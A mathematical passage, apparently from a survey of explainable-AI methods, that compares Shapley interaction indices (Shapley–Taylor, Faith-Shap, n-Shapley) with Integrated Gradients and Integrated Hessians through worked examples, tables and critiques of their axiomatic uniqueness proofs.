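Baniecki and colleagues trace the failure to the second step of the recursion, in which feature i receives a share of its own attribution. They keep i present throughout this step and divide its attribution among the other features only. For a synergy of s features, i's attribution is 1/s of the synergy when all the others are present and zero otherwise, so each of the s − 1 others gets 1/(s(s − 1)). Adding j's share of i's attribution to i's share of j's gives the pair 2/(s(s − 1)), which is its Shapley–Taylor share. The part left to i alone is its attribution when no other feature is present, which is its own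 synergy. This recursion therefore also produces the Shapley–Taylor index of order 2, without assuming interaction distribution.

### Faith-Shap as a best fit

Tsai and colleagues start from another property of the Shapley value. If one tries to predict the output at every mixed point by adding up scores for the features that are present, the Shapley values make the best predictions under a certain weighting of the points. *Faith-Shap* extends this to groups. It chooses scores E_T that minimise

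Σ μ(S) · [F(x_S) − F(x') − Σ E_T]²,

where the outer sum runs over all groups S and the inner one over the non-empty groups T inside S with at most k features. The weights are

μ(S) = (n − 1) / [C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|)].

The weight is infinite for the empty group and the full group, so the prediction must be exact for both, and exactness for the full group is the completeness property.

Tsai and colleagues call an index *faithful* if it is the best fit under some weighting. They prove that, apart from a constant factor, the weights above are the only ones whose best fit also satisfies linearity, symmetry, null feature and completeness, so Faith-Shap is the only faithful index that satisfies all four.

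Suppose a model with four features outputs 1 when all are present and 0 otherwise. Its only synergy is among all four features and equals 1. The weights depend only on group size, so the best fit gives every feature the same score a and every pair the same score b. The prediction is a for one feature, 2a + b for two, 3a + 3b for three, and 4a + 6b for all four. The prediction for all four must equal 1, so b = (1 − 4a)/6.

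There are C(4, j) groups of size j, and their weights add up to 3/(j(4 − j)). This is 1 for single features, 3/4 for pairs and 1 for triples. The quantity to minimise is therefore

a² + (3/4)(2a + b)² + (3a + 3b)².

Substituting for b turns it into

a² + (1 + 8a)²/48 + (1 + 2a)²/4.

Its derivative is 2a + (1 + 8a)/3 + (1 + 2a), which is zero when 20a = −4. So a = −1/5, and b = 3/10.

At order 2, the published formula divides a synergy of s features by giving each pair a share of 6/(s(s + 1)) and each feature a share of −2(s − 2)/(s(s + 1)). With s = 3, these shares are 1/2 and −1/6, the same as for n-Shapley values. The two indices therefore give identical scores for the running example, and distinguishing them requires an example with at least four features.

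### A four-feature synergy under each rule

The table shows how each index of order 2 divides a four-feature synergy of size 1. There are four single features and six pairs.

| Index | Each feature | Each pair | All features | All pairs | Total | Passes baseline test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | no |
| n-Shapley values | −1/4 | 1/3 | −1 | 2 | 1 | yes |
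| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 1/6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Faith-Shap | −1/5 | 3/10 | −4/5 | 9/5 | 1 | yes |
| Recursive Shapley | 1/16 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1 | no |
| Augmented Recursive Shapley | 1/16 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1 | yes |

The pair shares in the first four rows are weighted averages of the same quantity. Suppose, as for the attribution methods above, that each other feature is on with probability t. The pair's share for a given t is the probability that the other two members of the synergy are both on, which is t². The Shapley interaction index and n-Shapley values weight all t from 0 to 1 equally, which gives 1/3. Shapley–Taylor uses the weight 2(1 − t), which is largest when few other features are on, and gives 1/6. Faith-Shap uses 6t(1 − t), which is largest at t = 1/2, and gives 3/10.

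This also explains the name of the Shapley–Taylor index. Dhamdhere and colleagues expand the expected output as a Taylor series in t around t = 0, where every feature is absent. The terms below order k are the synergies of groups with fewer than k features. The groups of exactly k features share the remainder, which contains the synergies of all groups with k or more features.

### Why single features can score below zero

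In the four-feature example, switching on a feature never lowers the output at any mixed point, but n-Shapley values and Faith-Shap give every feature a negative score. We can see why by using the scores to predict the output for smaller groups, as in the Faith-Shap fit. The last column gives the weighted squared error that Faith-Shap minimises.

| Index | 1 feature present | 2 present | 3 present | 4 present | Error |
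|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | |
| n-Shapley values | −0.25 | −0.17 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.146 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 0.17 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.271 |
| Faith-Shap | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.138 |
| Augmented Recursive Shapley | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.367 |

Two features form one pair, three form three pairs and four form six. If the pairs alone account for an output of 1 when four features are present, they already predict 0.5 when three are present. Larger pair scores combined with negative feature scores keep the prediction closer to zero until the last feature is added. The negative score corrects for giving the pairs too much credit and does not mean that the feature lowers the output.

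The correction can be large. For a synergy of size 1 among ten features, n-Shapley values of order 2 give the individual features a total of −4 and the pairs a total of 5. Faith-Shap gives them about −1.45 and 2.45. As the number of features increases, the Faith-Shap totals approach −2 and 3, while the n-Shapley totals grow in magnitude without limit.

Tsai and colleagues applied Faith-Shap to a language model that rates film reviews, including one that begins "I have Never forgot this movie". The pair "Never forgot" scored 0.818, while each of the two words had a negative score. The negative scores may well mean that each word lowers the rating on its own, but a large positive synergy with other words would also push them down. To find out what a word does alone, one has to present it to the model without the others. The Shapley–Taylor score for a single word measures this effect.

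### Faith-Shap against Shapley–Taylor

Tsai and colleagues object that Shapley–Taylor favours the largest groups. A smaller group's score reflects only its effect when all other features are absent. The index must then assign everything else to the groups of k features, and it often does this badly.

Their main example is a team of up to 11 people. One person alone produces nothing. A larger team produces 1 unit per member, minus p for each pair, because any two people may fail to cooperate. They argue that a sensible explanation should give each person about 1 and each pair about −p.

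| Index of order 2 | Each person, p = 0.1 | Each pair, p = 0.1 | Each person, p = 0.2 | Each pair, p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faith-Shap | 0.95 | −0.091 | 0.95 | −0.191 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

With p = 0.1, a team of five produces 4 units. The relevant scores add up to 3.84 under Faith-Shap and 1 under Shapley–Taylor. With p = 0.2, the full team produces nothing because the losses cancel the gains, and every Shapley–Taylor score is zero even though teams of two to ten people do produce something.

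In a second example, 11 family members each decide whether to run a wind turbine. Every turbine earns 3 units, and the cost of building each one falls as more people join. The family already owns one turbine, so a single participant pays nothing. Shapley–Taylor gives each person 3 and each pair −0.29, while Faith-Shap gives each person 1.20 and each pair 0.07. Tsai and colleagues expect a positive interaction because building costs per turbine fall.

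Both examples make an exception for teams of one. Shapley–Taylor preserves it by assigning each person what they produce alone, which is 0 in the first example and 3 in the second. In the second example, two people with turbines earn only about 1.8 together, less than one person alone, so the interaction between the first two is strongly negative. Faith-Shap largely smooths over the exception, and in the first example it predicts 0.95 for a person who produces nothing alone. That example is also unusually hard for any second-order index because it has synergies above pairs, although Tsai and colleagues list it among games without them. Each triple has a synergy of −3, each group of four has 4, each group of five has −5, and so on.

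Dhamdhere and colleagues wrote before Faith-Shap existed, but their reasons for interaction distribution are also an argument against it. They want the score of a group smaller than k to reflect interactions of exactly that size, whereas under Faith-Shap every score can contain parts of larger synergies. They concede that the scores of the largest groups mix interactions of several sizes, and note that raising k reduces the mixing but makes the explanation longer.

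The majority function, a test case in "The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index", favours Shapley–Taylor. The paper regards this function as consisting entirely of interactions, and with three features, Shapley–Taylor of order 2 gives each feature 0 and each pair 1/3. The paper criticises the Shapley interaction index for giving every pair zero, but Faith-Shap does so too. The synergies are 1 for each pair and −2 for the triple, so Faith-Shap gives each pair 1 − 2/2 = 0 and each feature 2/6 = 1/3, which are the scores of a model with no interactions. Faith-Shap still fits the majority function better, with a weighted error of 2/9 compared with 4/9 for Shapley–Taylor.

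The dispute is therefore about what the scores should be used for. Faith-Shap is better at predicting the model's output across the mixed points, as it was designed to be, but only Shapley–Taylor guarantees that a score below the top order is a synergy. Each index also needs a requirement beyond the four basic axioms. Tsai and colleagues' view that faithfulness is the more natural requirement depends on wanting to predict the model's output at those points.

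### When the indices agree

All these differences come from synergies of more than k features. If a model has none, every linear index that satisfies completeness, null feature and the baseline test returns the synergies themselves.

To prove this, we write F as the constant F(x') plus its synergies φ_S, all of which involve at most k features. By linearity, we can score each part separately and add the results. The constant varies in no feature, so it contributes nothing to any score. For a single synergy φ_S, any group that contains a feature outside S scores zero by the null feature axiom, and any proper subgroup of S scores zero by the baseline test. By completeness, S then gets all of φ_S(x). When we add the scores over all synergies, each group T gets φ_T(x).

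The result covers n-Shapley values, Shapley–Taylor, Faith-Shap and augmented Recursive Shapley. It also covers gradient-based methods that meet the same axioms, since the proof doesn't require a method to use only the mixed points. It doesn't cover Recursive Shapley, because that method fails the baseline test. The Shapley interaction index gives the correct scores for groups of k features, but its scores for smaller groups include parts of the larger synergies.

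Bordt and von Luxburg prove the result for the first three indices. They state it for *generalized additive models* of order k, which are sums of functions that each depend on at most k features. By minimality, such a model has no synergy of more than k features under any baseline or under marginal removal. To check the case k = 1 in practice, they trained an additive model without interactions on US census data about commuting and estimated its Shapley values with Kernel SHAP, a common approximation. For the feature they plotted, the estimates lay almost exactly on the curve the model had learned.

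The agreement does not hold under conditional removal, which gives even x₁ + x₂ an interaction if the features are correlated. For features with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, the Shapley value of feature 1 is (1 + ρ/2)x₁ − (ρ/2)x₂, which depends on x₂.

Bordt and von Luxburg also explained a nearest-neighbour classifier that predicts income from ten features, using indices of increasing order, and plotted the score for age against age. At order 1, people of the same age got widely scattered scores, because each score included parts of the interactions between age and other features. The scatter shrank at orders 2 and 4. At order 10, where every group of features has its own score, the score for age depended on age alone.

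If two indices covered by the result differ at order k, the model must therefore have a synergy of more than k features. Indices can also agree when the model has such a synergy. For example, n-Shapley values and Faith-Shap of order 2 give the same scores for any model whose largest synergies involve three features, however strong those synergies are.

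## How Integrated Gradients divides a synergy by its powers

The interaction indices in the last section use only the model's outputs at the mixed points, so they cannot give the squared feature in x₁²x₂ a larger share. Integrated Gradients can, because it also uses the points in between. It moves all features from baseline to input together, along a straight line, and credits each feature with the change in output that its own movement causes:

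IGᵢ(x, x', F) = (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂xᵢ)(x' + t(x − x')) dt.

The variable t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, and ∂F/∂xᵢ is the model's slope in feature i. The score is therefore the average slope along the line times the feature's change from baseline to input.

In the running example, F = 3x₁ + x₁²x₂ + 2x₁x₂x₃², the points on the line from (0, 0, 0) to (2, 3, 1) are (2t, 3t, t), with t running from 0 to 1. The slope of F in feature 1 is 3 + 2x₁x₂ + 2x₂x₃². On the line this equals 3 + 12t² + 6t³, which averages 3 + 4 + 1.5 = 8.5. Feature 1 changes by 2, so its score is 2 × 8.5 = 17. The same calculation gives feature 2 a score of 7 and feature 3 a score of 6, whereas the Shapley values are 16, 10 and 4.

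### Cost sharing in ever smaller units

The formula comes from economics. In 1974 Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published a theory of games with infinitely many players, each too small to matter alone. Economists turned it into a rule for dividing a joint cost among customers who want different amounts of different goods. *Ordinal proportional cost sharing* (Wang and Zhu, 2002) cites a 1978 paper that applied the rule to internal telephone bills. Sundararajan and colleagues brought the rule to neural networks in 2017 and called it Integrated Gradients.

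*Aumann-Shapley Pricing* describes the link with the Shapley value by treating every unit of every good as a separate player and computing the Shapley value of that game. For features, we divide each one's movement from baseline to input into M equal steps, put all the steps in random order, and credit each feature with the total change its steps cause, averaged over the possible orders. With M = 1, this is the Shapley value, and feature 1 gets 6 of the 12 from x₁²x₂. With M steps it gets 8 − 2/M, which is 7 for two steps and 7.8 for ten. As M grows, its share approaches 8, its Integrated Gradients score for this term.

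We can derive 8 − 2/M by writing x₁²x₂ as x₁·x₁·x₂ and each factor as a sum of M steps. Multiplying out gives many small products, each with one step from every factor. In most of them, the two steps of feature 1 are different. Three steps must then be present, and two belong to feature 1, so feature 1 gets 2/3 of the product. In the remaining 1/M of the total, both x₁ factors use the same step, so only two steps must be present and feature 1 gets 1/2.

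### The rule for monomials

A monomial is a product of powers of (feature minus baseline). Let mⱼ be the power of feature j, and let |m| = m₁ + … + mₙ. On the straight line, every difference from the baseline is t times its final value, so the monomial is t^|m| times its value at the input. Its slope in feature i, multiplied by xᵢ − x'ᵢ, is mᵢ·t^(|m|−1) times that value. Integrating over t gives

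IGᵢ = [mᵢ / (m₁ + … + mₙ)] × (value of the monomial at the input).

Every factor gets an equal share, and a squared feature counts as two factors. The running example consists of three monomials:

| Term | Value at the input | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x₁ | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁²x₂ | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 2x₁x₂x₃² | 12 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 30 | 17 | 7 | 6 |

Most synergies contain many monomials, so Integrated Gradients does not divide them in a fixed ratio. For example, if the model is e^(x₁+x₂), the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 2), the pair's synergy is (e − 1)(e² − 1), or about 10.98. Feature 1 gets 42% of it and feature 2 gets 58%. For inputs close to the baseline, the split is almost even because the product x₁x₂ outweighs the terms with higher powers.

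### Is a split of 100 to 1 fair?

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, defend the rule using the example (x₁ − x'₁)^100·(x₂ − x'₂). If both features are 2 above their baselines, the output is 2^101. The Shapley value gives each feature half, which they consider naive because the calculation multiplies by feature 1 a hundred times and by feature 2 only once. Integrated Gradients gives 100/101 to feature 1 and 1/101 to feature 2, which they find equitable.

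This has some merit. Moving feature 1 back towards its baseline by 1% of the distance cuts the output by 63%, while the same change to feature 2 cuts it by 1%. But the output is zero if either feature is absent, and an equal split reflects that.

But the split of 100 to 1 also depends on how feature 1 is measured. Suppose the baseline is zero, x₁ is non-negative, and we record u = x₁^100 instead of x₁. The model becomes u·x₂, which makes the same predictions, but Integrated Gradients now gives each feature half. If we record x₁^a instead, for any positive a, feature 1 gets a share of 100/(100 + a). With a = 10,000, feature 2 gets 100 times as much as feature 1. The Shapley split is even for every a, because changing how a feature is measured does not change the synergies.

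Unlike a power of 100, a power of 2 is not unusual. A medical record might give a lesion's diameter or its area, and a sound's loudness might be recorded as amplitude or as signal power. In the running example, recording x₃² in place of x₃ changes the scores from 17, 7 and 6 to 18, 8 and 4.

Changing a feature's unit or zero point does not change the scores, a property that Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call *affine scale invariance*. If the baseline is zero, raising all features to the same power also preserves the scores, because the path from the baseline to the input remains a straight line. For example, with a black baseline, one can brighten an image by raising every pixel value to the same power without changing the scores, provided one adjusts the model to match. But a nonlinear change to one feature's scale relative to another's can change the scores. Calling the split of 100 to 1 fair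 therefore assumes that the features' scales are meaningful relative to each other, which one cannot establish from the function alone.

### What cost sharing gains and loses

Economists met the same problem earlier. Wang and Zhu repeat an example by Yves Sprumont in which two locations, A and B, lie at distances t₁ and t₂ from a destination, and the cost of travel is t₁ + √t₂ + t₁√t₂. If both distances are 1, the cost is 3, and the Aumann–Shapley rule charges 5/3 to A and 4/3 to B. If travel time is measured instead of distance, the formula becomes t₁ + t₂ + t₁t₂, and the rule charges each location 3/2. *Ordinal cost sharing* (Sprumont, 1998) proposes the axiom of *ordinality*, which requires the shares to stay the same under essentially any increasing change of measuring scale. The Shapley value satisfies this axiom, but the Aumann–Shapley rule does not.

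In return, the Aumann–Shapley rule offers *average cost pricing*. If all customers want the same good, so that the cost depends only on the total quantity, every unit has the same price. Suppose the cost is the cube of the total, one customer wants 1 unit and another wants 3. The total cost is 64, and the Aumann–Shapley rule charges 16 per unit, so the customers pay 16 and 48. Under the Shapley value they pay 19 and 45, which is 19 per unit for the small customer and 15 for the large one. If three people had split the large order into separate orders of one unit each, the Shapley value would have charged them 48 in total instead of 45. *Aumann-Shapley Pricing* shows that, for goods sold in indivisible units, the Aumann–Shapley rule is the only one with linearity and the null feature property under which customers never gain by merging or splitting their orders.

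Friedman and Moulin (1995), in *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus*, published in a journal in 1999, show how far one can combine such properties. They consider methods that add up over cost functions and charge nothing for a good that never affects the cost, and they test four further requirements:

- *Scale invariance*: changing the unit of a good, say from kilograms to pounds, does not change the shares.
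- *Demand monotonicity*: nobody pays less by demanding more.
- *Average cost pricing* for identical goods.
- *An upper bound* on each share when the goods are identical.

Scale invariance and average cost pricing together leave only the Aumann–Shapley rule. Scale invariance and demand monotonicity leave the random order values, which average over orders of the customers, as the Shapley value does, but may weight some orders more than others. Demand monotonicity and the upper bound leave serial cost sharing. No other combination of these properties is possible.

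So a method with average cost pricing must violate demand monotonicity, as Integrated Gradients does for min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0). When x₂ = 1 and x₁ rises from 0.9 to 1.1, the output rises from 0.9 to 1, but feature 1's score falls from 0.9 to 0, because feature 2 now has the smaller value along the whole line from the baseline to the input. Feature 1's Shapley value, by contrast, rises from 0.45 to 0.5.

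Ordinality and average cost pricing are also incompatible for methods that are additive and satisfy the null feature axiom. Wang and Zhu avoid the conflict by giving up additivity, so one can no longer score the terms of a function separately and add the results. Their method follows a curved path, chosen separately for each cost function, along which every good adds to the cost at a constant rate.

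Average cost pricing matters more for some machine-learning models than for others, depending on their features. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that it seems more sensible for sharing costs than for explaining models. Age and income, for example, are not units of the same good, so it makes little sense to add them. The pixels of a greyscale image are closer to being units of the same good, since they all measure brightness on one scale.

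### From monomials to other functions

The rule for monomials also determines Integrated Gradients for many other functions. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) consider *analytic* functions, which equal their Taylor series near every point. They add a *continuity* axiom about the Taylor polynomials T_l of F around the baseline, where T_l includes all terms of total power up to l. The axiom requires the method's scores for T_l to approach its scores for F as l grows.

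They prove that if a method satisfies linearity and this axiom, its scores for monomials determine its scores for every analytic function. Each T_l is a weighted sum of finitely many monomials, so linearity gives its scores. By the axiom, the scores for F are the limit of the scores for T_l. Integrated Gradients is therefore the only attribution method that satisfies both conditions and divides monomials in proportion to their powers. The theorem also covers interaction methods, so someone designing a new one that meets these conditions only needs to decide how it should divide monomials.

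This argument has a gap. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn justify the axiom by saying that the Taylor polynomials of an analytic function, and their derivatives, converge uniformly on the whole box of inputs. This is true of polynomials, exponentials and sines, but not of every analytic function. The logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns log-odds into probabilities, is analytic for all real z, but its Taylor series at 0 diverges once |z| exceeds π. This is because the function becomes infinite at the complex numbers πi and −πi, and a Taylor series at 0 cannot converge farther from 0 than the nearest such point. At z = 4 the function is 0.98, while its Taylor polynomials of degree 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 give 1.5, 0.17, 2.30, −1.15 and 4.44.

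Suppose a model is the logistic function of one feature, with baseline 0 and input 4. By completeness, the feature must score 0.48 for the model and 1, −0.33, 1.80, −1.65 and 3.94 for its Taylor polynomials. These scores swing more and more widely instead of approaching 0.48, so every complete attribution method, including Integrated Gradients, violates the continuity axiom. Such cases are common because many classifiers end with a logistic function. If the log-odds are 0 at the baseline, the Taylor series diverges once the predicted probability exceeds about 96%.

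We can repair the theorem by using other polynomials and changing the continuity axiom. We measure the distance between two functions by the largest difference, anywhere on the box, between their outputs or between any of their corresponding first derivatives. A standard extension of Weierstrass's approximation theorem shows that every continuously differentiable function F has a sequence of polynomials whose distance from F shrinks to zero. The new continuity axiom requires that whenever functions approach F in this sense, their scores approach the scores of F. The old proof then works, because each polynomial is a finite weighted sum of monomials centred at the baseline, so linearity gives its scores, and their limit gives the scores of F.

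Integrated Gradients satisfies the new axiom, because for any polynomial P

|IGᵢ(F) − IGᵢ(P)| ≤ |xᵢ − x'ᵢ| · max |∂F/∂xᵢ − ∂P/∂xᵢ|.

Integrated Gradients is therefore the only linear method that is continuous in this sense and divides monomials by their powers. The result now holds for all continuously differentiable functions, including those that are not analytic. For methods that use second derivatives, the distance must include those as well. The Shapley value also satisfies the new axiom and differs from Integrated Gradients in its rule for monomials.

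### The first uniqueness claim and its faults

When Sundararajan and colleagues introduced Integrated Gradients, they supported it with a uniqueness argument in two steps, and both steps turned out to be faulty. The argument concerns *path methods*, which work like Integrated Gradients but may follow any path γ from baseline to input:

Aᵢ = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂xᵢ)(γ(t)) · γᵢ'(t) dt.

The Shapley value is an average of path methods. Each order of switching on the features corresponds to a path along the edges of the box.

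The first step was the claim that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, null feature and implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues took this claim from a 2004 theorem by Eric Friedman about cost sharing. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn point out in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) that Friedman's theorem assumes costs that never fall as demand rises, and shares that are never negative. A neural network's output can fall as an input rises, so an input's score must be allowed to be negative. Allowing negative scores also allows paths that double back, which Friedman's theorem excludes.

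For example, with the function x₁x₂, baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), a path can go once around the square, through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) back to (0, 0), and then through (1, 0) to (1, 1). This path method satisfies all four axioms. It gives feature 1 a score of −1 and feature 2 a score of 2, even though raising either feature never lowers the output. No average over paths that only move forward can produce these scores.

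Lundstrom and colleagues repair the first step with an axiom called *non-decreasing positivity*, which requires that no score be negative if the output never falls as features move from baseline to input. When this axiom replaces implementation invariance, which holds here by definition, the methods that satisfy the axioms are exactly the weighted averages over *monotone* paths, on which no feature reverses direction. They found the same error in two later uniqueness claims, and left open whether every method that satisfies the original axioms is an average over paths of some kind.

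The second step claimed that Integrated Gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry, meaning that two interchangeable features get equal scores if they have the same input value and the same baseline value. Miguel Lerma and Mirtha Lucas showed in 2021 that this condition is too weak, since it says nothing about features with different values. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the example of a path on which feature i moves as

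γᵢ(t) = x'ᵢ + (xᵢ − x'ᵢ)·t^((xᵢ − x'ᵢ)²).

Symmetry holds because two features that cover the same distance move in step, but the path bends when the distances differ. For x₁x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 2), this path gives scores of 0.4 and 1.6, while Integrated Gradients gives 1 and 1. Affine scale invariance rules out such paths, because we can rescale every feature to run from 0 to 1, where symmetry forces the path to be straight, and the path stays straight when we undo the rescaling.

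### Which assumption excludes the Shapley value?

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove four characterisations of Integrated Gradients. The Shapley value satisfies many of the same axioms, so in each case one assumption has to exclude it:

| Assumptions | What excludes the Shapley value |
|---|---|
| one monotone path, symmetry preservation, affine scale invariance | one path |
| linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity, proportionality | proportionality |
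| linearity, completeness, null feature, symmetric monotonicity | symmetric monotonicity |
| linearity, continuity under Taylor approximation, the rule for monomials | the rule for monomials |

The best reason for using only one path is speed. Lundstrom and colleagues report that 20 to 300 gradient evaluations are recommended for Integrated Gradients, while an exact Shapley value requires 2ⁿ model outputs. This speed does not make the resulting division fairer.

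Proportionality, also called average cost pricing, requires the scores to be proportional to the feature values when the model depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero.

*Symmetric monotonicity* requires that if one model's slope in feature i is never greater than another model's slope in feature j, then feature i's score per unit of movement is not greater than feature j's. It also requires a feature at its baseline value to score zero. For example, take baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The function x₂³/3 involves only feature 2, which must get all of its output, 1/3. The function's slope in x₂ is x₂², which is also the slope of x₁x₂² in x₁. Feature 1 must therefore get 1/3 of x₁x₂², in agreement with the rule for monomials. The Shapley value gives it 1/2. The full proof repeats this step for every monomial, then approximates the model's slope by polynomials on the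 whole box, which avoids the problem with Taylor series. The proof's weak point is the axiom, since someone who thinks slopes in age cannot be compared with slopes in income has no reason to accept it.

Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a blog post about attribution inside neural networks, gives a different argument for the straight-line path. The activations of a hidden layer form a vector, which one can describe equally well in many coordinate systems. If one rotates the coordinates so that the vector lies along a single axis, the post argues, that axis should get all the credit. Any path that leaves the straight line gives some credit to other axes. The proof still relies on the claim that the original axioms allow only path methods, so it needs non-decreasing positivity or something similar. The rotation argument is also much less convincing for input features, because a mixture of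 age and income is a less natural coordinate than age. In the comments, one reader rejected completeness and saw no reason to care about the slope at the baseline. The reply was that scores hardly count as attributions without some constraint of this kind.

### Networks with kinks

Many networks are not smooth. A ReLU unit outputs max(0, z), whose slope jumps from 0 to 1 at z = 0. Integrated Gradients still works with such kinks as long as the straight line only crosses them. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn replace every ReLU in a network with the smooth *softplus* function ln(1 + e^(αz))/α, which approaches ReLU as α grows. They prove that the scores for the smooth networks approach those for the original if almost every point on the line lies away from the kinks.

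For example, min(x₁, x₂) equals x₂ − ReLU(x₂ − x₁). With baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), feature 1 scores 0.72 in the smooth version with α = 1, 0.97 with α = 10 and 0.997 with α = 100. As α grows, the score approaches 1, which is feature 1's score for the original function.

The condition fails for the earlier example of max(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), because the two features are equal at every point on the line. A small increase in either feature alone raises the maximum by the same amount, but a small decrease leaves it unchanged, so neither slope exists anywhere on the line. Integrated Gradients is therefore undefined, even though the pair has a synergy of −1.

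How smoothing divides this −1 depends on which smooth approximation is used. Writing the maximum as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂ and replacing ReLU with softplus gives each feature a score of 1/2 for every α, which matches the Shapley value. But ln(1 + e^(αz+c))/α also approaches ReLU as α grows, for any fixed number c. With c = 1, feature 1 scores 0.73 and feature 2 scores 0.27, again for every α. Varying c can produce any split in which both scores are positive.

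Inputs close to the tie are also a problem. At (1.01, 1), feature 1 gets the whole output of 1.01 and feature 2 gets nothing, while at (1, 1.01) the scores are reversed. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that such a jump cannot happen if the model's slopes change gradually. If the slope in feature i never exceeds M in size, the gradient changes at a rate of at most L, and the feature's range has length r, then a small change in the input changes the feature's score by at most M + Lr/2 times the size of that change.

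Exact ties can easily occur in images. In an area of uniform brightness, neighbouring pixels have equal values all along the line from a black baseline, so a unit that takes their maximum is at a kink the whole way. Software still returns scores because its differentiation rules pick some slope at a tie, so the scores depend on the programmers' convention as well as on the model.

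## Interactions from higher derivatives: Integrated Hessians and Sum of Powers

Integrated Gradients accounts for the powers inside a synergy but scores only single features. In 2021 Janizek and colleagues extended it to pairs of features by applying it to its own output. They called the method *Integrated Hessians* after the Hessian, the table of a function's second derivatives.

### Applying Integrated Gradients to itself

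A feature's Integrated Gradients score is itself a function of the input, so we can apply the method again to measure how much each feature contributes to that score. For the function x₁x₂ with baseline (0, 0), feature 1's score is x₁x₂/2. Applying Integrated Gradients to this score attributes x₁x₂/4 to each feature.

For two different features i and j in any smooth model, the calculation has three steps:

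1. Write j's score at a general point y as (yⱼ − x'ⱼ) ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂xⱼ)(x' + s(y − x')) ds.
2. Take the slope of this score in feature i. The first derivative of F becomes a second derivative, and a factor of s comes out.
3. Average that slope along the line y = x' + t(x − x') and multiply by xᵢ − x'ᵢ. On this line yⱼ − x'ⱼ equals t(xⱼ − x'ⱼ), which adds a factor of t.

Swapping i and j gives the same result, and the pair's score is the sum of the two:

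IH_{i,j} = 2(xᵢ − x'ᵢ)(xⱼ − x'ⱼ) ∫₀¹∫₀¹ st · (∂²F/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ)(x' + st(x − x')) ds dt.

For a feature's score with itself, step 2 also has to differentiate the factor yᵢ − x'ᵢ, which adds a term with a first derivative:

IH_{i} = (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) ∫₀¹∫₀¹ (∂F/∂xᵢ)(x' + st(x − x')) ds dt + (xᵢ − x'ᵢ)² ∫₀¹∫₀¹ st · (∂²F/∂xᵢ²)(x' + st(x − x')) ds dt.

The pair's formula depends on s and t only through their product u = st, so it reduces to a single integral:

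IH_{i,j} = 2(xᵢ − x'ᵢ)(xⱼ − x'ⱼ) ∫₀¹ u ln(1/u) · (∂²F/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ)(x' + u(x − x')) du.

In a model with two features, the pair's synergy is the integral of the mixed derivative over the whole rectangle between baseline and input, but Integrated Hessians uses that derivative only along the diagonal. It gives the most weight to points about 37% of the way along and none to the ends. With the factor of 2, the weights add up to ½, so if the mixed derivative is constant, the pair's score is half its synergy.

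### The rule for monomials, at any order

Integrated Gradients gives feature i a share mᵢ/|m| of a monomial, where mᵢ is the feature's power and |m| is the sum of all the powers. Applying it twice multiplies the shares:

- feature i alone gets mᵢ²/|m|² of the monomial,
- the pair {i, j} gets 2mᵢmⱼ/|m|².

The numerators are the terms in the expansion of (m₁ + … + mₙ)². Lundstrom and Razaviyayn extend the rule to order k by applying Integrated Gradients k times. To find the share of a group T, one expands (m₁ + … + mₙ)^k, adds up the terms that contain exactly the features in T, and divides the sum by |m|^k. At order 3, for example, the numerator is 3mᵢ²mⱼ + 3mᵢmⱼ² for a pair and 6mᵢmⱼmₗ for a triple.

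We can write the monomial as a list of factors, so that x₁²x₂ is x₁, x₁, x₂. The share of T is the probability that k factors drawn at random from this list, with replacement, come from exactly the features in T.

Butler and colleagues reached the same scores in October 2025 by treating attribution as an operation on functions. Let Aᵢ be the operation that turns a model F into feature i's score, regarded as a function of the input. The second-order scores are AᵢAⱼF, the third-order scores are AᵢAⱼAₗF, and so on. Summing the scores over one index gives the scores one order lower. Their method can also keep A₁A₁A₂F and A₁A₂A₂F separate, whereas Lundstrom and Razaviyayn add both to the score of {1, 2}. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between the two is hard to interpret and suggest that adding them may give clearer pictures.

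### Half of x₁x₂ goes to the wrong groups

With baseline zero, x₁x₂ is a pure interaction, because it is zero whenever either feature is zero. Integrated Hessians nevertheless assigns only half of its value to the pair, and a quarter to each feature. At the input (2, 3), where the product is 6, the pair scores 3 and each feature scores 1.5. The method therefore fails the baseline test for interactions, as Recursive Shapley does.

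In the drawing picture, this happens because factors go back into the pool, so two draws from x₁ and x₂ produce the same feature half of the time. The removal operations behind the synergies are projections, because removing a feature twice has the same effect as removing it once. The attribution operation Aᵢ lacks this property, since A₁ turns x₁x₂ into x₁x₂/2, and applying it again gives x₁x₂/4. But in an additive model, AᵢAᵢF equals AᵢF and all the pair scores are zero, so Integrated Hessians is exact there.

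In a monomial of two features, the pair gets at most half of the value, and less when the powers are unequal. For x₁^100·x₂, the pair gets 2% and feature 1 alone gets 98%. Raising the order does not increase the share given to the whole group. At order n, a group of n features has its own score, but it gets only n!/nⁿ of the features' product, which is 22% for three features and 0.04% for ten.

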